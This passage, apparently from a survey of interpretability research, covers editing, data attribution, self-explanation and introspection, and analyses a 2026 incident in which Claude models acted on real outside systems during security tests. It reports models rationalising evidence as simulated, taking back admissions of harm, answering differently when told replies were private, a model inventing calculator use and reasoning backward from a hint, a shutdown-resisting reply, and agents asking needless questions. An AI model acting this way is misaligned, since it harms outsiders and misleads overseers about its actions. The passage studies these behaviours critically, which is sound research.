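For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

In GPT-J, edits at a given layer generally did not work better for the facts that tracing found there, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

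Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a corrupted prompt, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

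Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers have written to the residual stream. In their view, causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing experiments show where one can best change the answer.

Later work found that how well causal tracing predicts editing success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between causal tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in one called Dream. Dream's correlation was lower because edits kept working in layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so Dream's low correlation doesn't come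 from a fault in one tracing method.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a behavior is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined a claim that truthfulness depends on a few attention heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, they selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than editing random heads.

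They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the selected heads and at random sets of 16 heads both worked about as well as tuning all the attention layers for truthfulness. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective, and none of those five heads had stood out in the original selection.

An edit trained in this way can give a head a function it didn't have before, so the edit shows that the head can control the behaviour, but not that it did so in an earlier run. Ablating or patching the head's original activation is better evidence about what produced an existing output, because it tests what the head contributed in that run.

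### Needless questions from agents

Even when researchers find the activations that control a mistake, they may not know what led the model to make it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. An agent told to "Ship the Sam draft now" might ask which draft the user means, even when only one is addressed to Sam. Four of the five models asked such questions on more than 80% of clear requests.

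A simple rule-based program marked the points where a supervisor would have had to step in. A direction learned from these labels separated asking from acting in the activations. Changing the activation along that direction at the last token of the prompt turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions. Random directions changed at most one case in 74. But the change had to go well past the average value for acting. Stopping at the average worked on only 12% to 20% of cases in four of the models.

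This locates the decision to ask in all five models, but they seem to have made the mistake in two different ways. In four of them, the activations also correctly represented the request as clear, and changing this representation did not affect whether the model asked a question. In the fifth, Phi-4, this representation was different when the model asked a needless question. Training to recognise ambiguity might therefore help Phi-4, but the other four models already recognised it.

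Knowing where an output went wrong was also an unreliable guide to fixing it permanently. Zavattari and colleagues compared fine-tuning only the layers they had identified with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections. The targeted version was consistently better in one model and worse in three, and results for Phi-4 changed from run to run. They wrote a rule in advance to predict which method would work better, but that rule and a revised version both failed.

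In a simpler case, three models often repeated a question that the user had already answered, because the agent's earlier question was missing from its prompt. The repetition stopped when the researchers changed the surrounding software to include that question. Nobody needed to look inside the models to find this cause. An investigator who began with the activations would probably have found some that produced the repetition, and might have been able to suppress them, but the question would still have been missing from the prompt.

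The experiments used a very small test environment with three items to choose from. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on the same kind of request, and only five of 13 candidate model families were suitable.

### What the shape of a graph explains

One can also look for patterns in the whole attribution graph instead of locating one component. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* for systems that retrieve documents and add them to the model's prompt. These systems often give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right information.

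Guo and colleagues built graphs for answers by LLaMA-3 8B on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, with influence spread over more nodes, while those for incorrect answers were more fragmented and often depended on a few central nodes. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers.

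A classifier trained on the graphs was, on average, 11.53% more accurate at identifying wrong answers than the model was when asked whether its answer was correct. Some of this advantage may come from the classifier's training on hundreds of labelled examples, since the model had no such training for judging its own answers.

The comparison also involves different questions, and harder ones could produce both more errors and shallower graphs. The shape would then reflect the difficulty of the question rather than cause the error. To look for the cause, Guo and colleagues examined how influence moved between parts of the text. In wrong answers, less influence passed among the words of the question, and more went straight from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved documents. They concluded that the model was relying on passages that looked relevant without fully accounting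 for what the question asked.

They tested this by changing the model's attention. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the text the model was generating. On 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. The model had originally got about 290 questions wrong, and the changes reduced that by about 34.

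The experiment shows that attention contributes to some of these failures. But it tested three changes together and compared the result only with the unmodified model, so it's unclear which change helped, or whether another adjustment of similar size would have worked as well. Most of the wrong answers also remained wrong with the changes in place.

The shape of the graph explains even less about a single wrong answer. It shows that the answer resembles others that were wrong, which is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't identify the passage that misled the model or explain why that passage had such a strong effect.

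### Beyond the weights

Even a perfect trace would not explain why the model's weights have the values they do. In the toy graph for "The Colosseum is in", the "Colosseum" feature raised the "Rome" feature because the virtual weight between them was 0.8. That number comes from weights that training set before the prompt arrived, and the activations from a run of the finished model contain no record of training.

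The ideal test of whether a training example affected an output is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact answers require retraining, which is why researchers rely on estimates. Retraining a large model separately for every document would be impossible.

*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. If $z$ is a training example and $q$ is the output to be explained, the influence of $z$ on $q$ is

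$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on a text, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. $\nabla L$ lists how sensitive that loss is to each weight. $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. An example has a positive influence if training on it makes the output more likely.

Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples. The sensitivity is 0.5 for one of those examples and 0.4 for the output, and the curvature is 2. The example's influence is 0.4 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.1, so removing it would raise the loss on the output by about 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. A real model has billions of weights, so $H$ would have billions of rows and columns, and researchers have to approximate it.

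Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one output they examined, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the most influential texts were related to the reply by theme. The top one was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

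Measuring the influence of training texts helps distinguish between possible origins of a reply. If the reply was copied from one document, that document should have a very large influence on it. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts. They also found a surprising limit on what models learn from a text. The influence of a training example fell to almost zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

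The estimates have serious limitations, many of which Grosse and colleagues list. They searched only part of the training data and considered only the weights in the feed-forward blocks. They also examined only pretraining, although the assistant in the shutdown example had been through further training. Haiku's tendency to decline questions about unknown people probably came from such further training, so the same analysis would have missed its main source. Influence functions describe the effect of small changes around the finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining it without the example.

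Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the estimates from influence functions by retraining in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a certain kind of grammar or supported a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the grammar or fact, the removed sentences must have mattered, and influence functions should rank them highly.

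The results varied widely. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were of the kind the researchers had removed. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26% on two collections of text. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. With the method the researchers found most consistent, 66% of the top sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris but not France.

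The estimates may still have been right, because a model may learn facts partly from such fragments. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, so the models often got the facts right without them. These were small models trained once each, and the results may not hold for larger ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates were only weakly related to the effects of removing or reweighting training data.

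A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is available to search. For a typical response, the tool finds matching passages among trillions of tokens within about 4.5 seconds. An exact match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but not that it would have written something else without that document, and many documents may contain the same phrase.

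Matching also works poorly when a model combines several sources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that the matches don't explain how the model combined them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's answers to moral dilemmas. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in its decision. The decision was probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would account for part of the difference, but the matches would still do little to explain why the model reached that decision.

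### The replies in Russian

Activations can sometimes suggest where to look in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, which seemed a possible cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, which puts activations into words, to read what the model represented before it replied. The NLA's text repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, not English. These references began before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so its choice of language did not depend on that word.

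In each of five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the NLA's text mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be responding to very slight hints about the user's native language.

This suggested a specific error in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in their original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to detect signs of the original language and reply in it. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

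In this case, the NLA located a representation of the language, and changing the prompt ruled out the obvious cue. Neither result established the origin of the behaviour, but together they suggested what to search for in the training data. Finding the faulty examples there is good evidence that they caused the behaviour, although retraining without them would be a more direct test. The search required access to Anthropic's training data, which outside researchers don't have.

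The explanation from training also makes the behaviour look less strange. A user would see a Russian reply to an English prompt as a mistake, but the model learned to reply this way from the faulty examples.

### From a cause to a reason

It is tempting to summarise the Russian case by saying that the model replied in Russian because it thought the user was Russian. Explanations like this usually rest on two findings, that a feature caused the output and that the feature means something. The full argument needs two more premises:

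1. The feature was active, and changing it would have changed the output.
2. The feature means M.
3. The feature had this effect because it means M.
4. If something that means M affects an output because it means M, then M is the model's reason for producing the output.
5. Therefore, the model produced the output because of M.

The experiments with "known answer" features support premise 1 in the case of Haiku's invented answer, though the changes they made were much larger than anything in the original run.

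Premise 2 is harder to establish because the same trace fits two labels for the features, and each label gives a different reason for the answer. If the features mean "I know the answer", they misrepresented what Haiku knew. If they mean "this name is familiar", they were correct, but Haiku answered based on familiarity, which wasn't sufficient.

An example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows why premise 3 is needed. A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but they would have broken the glass even if they had meant nothing. Similarly, a feature could mean M and affect the output without its meaning playing any part in that effect.

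To test premise 3, one can change the meaning and see whether the output changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this when they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that also contained a formula rewarding even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As with the rabbit poem, they altered an activation by editing its NLA description, this time replacing references to reward with references to penalty. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing how the model represented the reward. This is much better evidence for premise 3 than showing that the output changes when a feature is removed.

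Even then, premise 4 can fail. Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought upsets him so much that he loosens his grip by accident. His desire caused what he did and its content fits, but he didn't let go for that reason. A feature could likewise have the right meaning and the right effect without being the model's reason for anything.

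One response is that the mechanism is all there is to explain. On this view, if we knew everything about how the "known answer" features arise and what they do on other prompts, we would have nothing left to learn about why Haiku answered. "It thought it knew" would be a convenient summary of the mechanism. Davidson's climber example would show only that some mechanisms don't count as acting for a reason, and a more detailed account of the mechanism could distinguish those from the ones that do.

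In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) makes a related argument about meaning: where we can specify which outputs are correct, arranging its operations to produce them is enough for a system's outputs to have meaning. On this definition, a system "knows" a subject if a mechanism of fixed size can correctly answer an ever-growing range of questions, whereas a system that has to store every answer separately has only memorised them.

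This definition fits addition well, because a fixed procedure can handle an unlimited number of sums, but it fits the authorship of papers badly, because there is no general rule for working out who wrote what. Choi's argument also concerns meaning, so it could support the claim that a feature means M but not the claim that M was the model's reason. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality (a state's capacity to be about something) to separate work.

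The opposing view is that reasons belong to a different level of description from internal mechanisms. Giving someone's reason for an action means showing how it made sense given what they believed and wanted. Two systems could share a reason even if their internal parts had nothing in common. For a follower of Dennett, the evidence for a belief is a pattern in behaviour across many situations, so a trace of one output could never establish that a model has one. The trace might still help rule out a proposed belief, for example by showing that the model had no access to the relevant information.

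This view seems to make beliefs too easy to have. We can say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it believes the room is cold. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, but he thought talk of beliefs is worthwhile only when it lets us predict things we couldn't easily predict otherwise.

On either view, more experiments would help decide whether Haiku believed it knew a paper by Karpathy or only recognised his name. In the first case, it should tend to give the same title when researchers reword the question. In the second, it might be just as likely to invent other details about him, such as where he went to school. Asking Haiku for its reason would not settle the matter, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match its computation.

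## Does the model's own explanation match the trace?

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it why it gave an answer, which is much easier than building an attribution graph. But the model writes its explanation in a separate computation from the one that produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has answered "95" to an arithmetic problem and a user asks how it got that answer, the software runs the model again on a longer text that includes the problem, the answer and the follow-up question.

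When the model writes its explanation, attention heads at the new positions can read some of the earlier computation from the positions where the model worked out the sum. But a head in layer 20 can read only what the first 19 layers wrote there, and the final layer's output can affect the explanation only through the token "95". The explanation also need not draw on any of this. The sum and the answer are both in the text, and the model could produce a plausible explanation from those alone.

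### Carrying the one

The Anthropic team that traced Haiku's addition compared the trace with Haiku's own explanation. After Haiku gave a one-word answer to 36 + 59, the team asked it to describe briefly how it got there. Its explanation was that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The team then built a graph for the "95" in this conversation. It showed the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum, and neither graph had a step for carrying the 1.

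Part of Haiku's account fits the trace, since both involve combining 6 and 9. The rest describes the method schools teach. According to the team, models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training data, which is a different process from learning to add. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it, because the team traced the answer and not the words of the explanation.

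### Reasoning that comes before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to explain an answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to produce the answer. The team traced three examples in which Haiku wrote out its reasoning.

In one case, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it working out the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no calculation behind the number. The team calls this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning making something up without caring whether it is true. Because the graphs are incomplete, the team can't rule out a calculation that the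 method missed.

The last example also included a suggestion from the user, who claimed to have got 4 by working out the problem by hand. Haiku had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by, so Haiku had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

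When the team suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working in the cosine problem always arrived at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it still got the right root, with some second-guessing. Anyone who can send prompts could run this test, which would show that the cosine answer depended on the suggestion, but not that Haiku had reached it by division.

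A reader could not have told honest from backward reasoning by the intermediate value alone, because the square root of 0.64 is also 0.8. But the team chose these examples knowing roughly what they would find, and real cases may be harder. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why Haiku used the user's suggestion.

### A cause that the explanation leaves out

Suppose a hint changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions the hint. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that two different computations could produce this. The model may have written the explanation without drawing on the hint, or the hint may have influenced the explanation without the model naming it. The transcript would be the same either way, so reading more transcripts can't show which one happened.

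Eftekharizadeh began each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. This raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

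Looking inside the model doesn't automatically settle the question either, because several findings that look like evidence have other possible causes. Eftekharizadeh's standard requires a control for each one, which repeats the procedure with the information about the expert's choice removed:

| Finding | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect on the explanation | They matter for writing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
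| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert named a different wrong option |
| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named | The explanation never uses it | A direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the options |

Only the excess over the control counts as evidence. If $\Delta$ is the change in the explanation, then

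$$\text{specific effect}=\Delta(\text{intervention})-\Delta(\text{control}).$$

The standard also requires the researcher to report the size of each edit to the activations, because a larger edit may have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

In the experiments, the prompt fixed the model's answer and ended with a request to explain it, so an intervention could change only the explanation. Copying activations from the answering run changed the probabilities of the explanation's first word by 0.194 on the paper's scale. The change was 0.189 when the activations came from a run in which the expert had named another option, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said. The 0.194 change is therefore weak evidence that the explanation draws on the decision.

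A direction in the activations also predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it had 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. That effect was mostly not specific to the expert's choice, since a direction fitted to scrambled options reproduced 61% to 76% of it, above the 50% limit set in advance. A random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations had a much smaller effect, so if it had been the only control, the effect of the erasure would have looked specific.

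None of the three models passed. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of two tests, but the edit along the real direction was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as the control edits, which could account for the difference.

Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes only that use of the hint is "not established". The erasing test changed one position, in a layer chosen because the expert's choice was easiest to read there. The sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, where it could still influence the explanation by another route. The test might therefore show only a tiny effect even if the hint had shaped the explanation.

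### Reports that depend on activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether a model can report on its activations at all by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, changes when the internal state changes, and does not come from the model reading its own output. The model must also recognise the state internally, not merely have an impulse to say a word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last requirement.

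The main experiment used directions for 50 words. To get each direction, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, it reported an injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

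In the successful trials, the model reported noticing something before it had named the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found no such effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions.

Another experiment comes closer to asking a model about an answer it has already given. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. But when Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the activations before the forced reply, the model often accepted the word as intended. Adding the direction only after the reply did not have a similar effect.

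This is good evidence that a model's later report can depend on its earlier activations. It also shows that such a report can be wrong. Lindsey had chosen the word, but the report described it as the model's own choice and gave a made-up reason for it.

### Introspection or noticing something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that its activations have been changed. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they failed to distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues could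 not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

They also re-examined a test in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the embeddings of the input words did at least as well as the model, so predicting the labels didn't require access to those activations.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the injection experiment in large open models and found that models can detect an anomaly even when they can't reliably identify its content. That would limit the value of self-reports for explaining an output, because a reader can't tell from "something is unusual" what caused it.

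Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less evidence that models can report on their own computation. Eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters were tested on whether they could report that someone had altered their computation. Their reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations of two of the models did contain this information, since a simple classifier could use them to detect the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Another model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647.

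*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than Ferrara's for models of similar size. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, and three models had to name the token or answer "none". Average accuracy on the injected trials ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing among the tokens. The set-up may explain some of the difference from Ferrara's result, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that model located best.

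They also traced how the injection affected the report. A group of attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the later heads to a different token, the models most often named that token instead. At least for this artificial task, the reports therefore depended on the model's internal state through identifiable attention heads.

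Models may also be able to report more than they usually do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models became able to detect injections after the training that turns them into assistants, not during pretraining. Removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained direction improved it by about 75%.

### Training models to explain themselves

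Another approach is to teach models to explain their computations, using the results of interpretability experiments as the right answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three tasks:

1. Given a feature's direction, describe the texts that activate it.
2. Given an activation from another prompt, predict whether and how patching it in would change the output.
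3. Given a multiple-choice question with a hint, predict whether and how removing the hint would change the answer.

For each task, they trained a copy of the model under study and a different model on the same explanations. They then compared the copy with the different model and with the original model, which had not had this training. For features, they studied Llama-3.1-8B and used Qwen3-8B as the different model. For the remaining tasks, they studied Qwen3-8B and used Llama-3.1-8B as the different model.

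| Task | Trained copy of the same model | Different trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (judge's score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the effect of patching (% exactly right) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made by far the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although about half of its answers changed. On the feature task, the trained copy also beat the 58.5 scored by a method that reused the description of the most similar feature in the training data.

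These models are not recalling how they produced an earlier answer. On the first two tasks, the researchers insert an activation into the model's input, much as with an activation oracle. On the hint task, a copy with nearly the same weights may be able to predict what the original would answer without the hint. This prediction can be very useful to an investigator, who can check it by removing the hint, but it is about the model's behaviour rather than its computation. Training also changes the copy, so it is explaining the model as it was before that training.

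### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the answer is yes, but the explaining model's similarity to the model it explains seems to matter more than whether they are the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as the trained copy did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Lindsey cites a similar argument by other researchers, who found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

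Evidence from behaviour is also mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning helps models generalise what they learn about themselves, but does not establish what information they use.

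Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary explanations, without special training, from 18 models. A second model saw a question and the first model's answer, and had to predict its answer to a slightly different question. The researchers measured how much the explanation improved these predictions as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

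If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0%, roughly nine-tenths as much, with those of other models. Only a small part of the explanation's value therefore seems to come from the model's knowledge of itself.

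Some self-explanations made predictions worse. For the ten models reported in detail, the explanation left every predictor with the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

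### When a self-report adds evidence

One practical check is to give the same transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the answer. If the second model gives the same explanation, the first model's self-report may contain nothing that couldn't be inferred from the visible text. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would probably fail this check, because anyone who knows school arithmetic could write it after seeing "36 + 59 = 95".

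*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes one such comparison. A model correctly reported its sampling temperature, which looked like introspection, but another model could infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the text. The first model's reports also followed the style of the writing more than the actual setting. The software applies the temperature outside the network, so the activations could reflect it only through the text.

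A self-report that agrees with the trace is weak confirmation if an outsider would have guessed the same thing. The self-report adds more when it leads to a specific prediction that the outsider would not make, and an experiment confirms it. For example, if a model attributes its answer to a detail that other readers overlook, an investigator can remove that detail and see whether the answer changes. A change would support the explanation even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it.

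To show that the model consulted its original computation when explaining its answer, an investigator has to change the activations behind the answer while keeping the text fixed. The explanation must then change in the expected way, and by more than it does under a matched control. Leaving a cause out of the explanation doesn't show that the model failed to consult that computation, since the model may have used the cause without naming it.

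## What did these methods show about a real incident?

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had acted on real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to obtain a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model acted on outsiders' systems while mostly writing that their surroundings were simulated. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as real but wrote that the target was part of the exercise.

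Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) explained these runs mainly by the Claude models' belief that the systems they found were part of the simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that the models had written it down. On this account, the belief was arguably reasonable, so the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend).

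Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew part of this explanation. The company accepted that it had claimed too much about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Researchers reached this conclusion by reading the models' chains of thought more thoroughly, asking follow-up questions, rerunning edited transcripts and examining activations.

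### What the model wrote

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that carrying out its plan on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. After that, it usually treated realistic details as evidence of an elaborate simulation. In five places, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It was not considering a harmful action in any of the five, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care about the difference.

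A reader of this text can't tell an honest mistake from a search for an excuse. To help distinguish them, Anthropic showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time and without context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question in 27%.

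Some of this gap comes from the method, because researchers asked the separate instances whether the evidence was real, but nobody asked the model during the run. Even if every case where the model did not address whether the evidence was real had counted as "real", the figure for the run would have been only 28%.

Mythos 5 also had a legitimate reason for doubt that the separate instances lacked, since its prompt had ruled out internet access. Suppose this made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new piece of evidence was three times as likely on the real internet. After one piece, a simulation would still be 33 times as likely. After five independent pieces, the odds would favour the real internet by

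$$3^5 : 99 = 243 : 99,$$

or about 2.5 to 1. Actual evidence is less independent than this, because a good simulation would fake many details at once. Still, a long series of realistic details should have made the model more willing to say that its environment might be real. Its answers to follow-up questions moved in the opposite direction.

### What it answered when asked

Researchers question a model about an earlier moment by cutting the transcript at that point, inserting a message from a human and sampling a reply. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of the sampled replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share soon fell to about 15% and was near zero by the time the model carried out the plan.

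Twice during the run, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary. The share of replies acknowledging possible real effects dropped to near zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second. The answers therefore seem to have depended on how the context presented the evidence as well as on the evidence itself.

The replies also depended on who would supposedly read them. When a question included an assurance that the reply was private, the share of replies acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The share was slightly lower just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic regards both effects as small.

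When the model did admit some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, when asked why it was going ahead despite having put the chance that its target was real at 5%, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

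Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes. This assumes the model had a settled belief to report, but it might have generated each answer to fit the question. Small changes in a question's wording also affected the answers. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different kind of answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

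The research model admitted bias more often than Mythos 5 did. When researchers described how the research model had treated the evidence and asked whether this was biased, every reply conceded the point at least partly, and 60% conceded it fully. The question was leading, but a leading question doesn't guarantee an admission. Only about 23% of Mythos 5's replies admitted bias when it was asked about a key step in its own transcript.

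### Changing the evidence and running the model again

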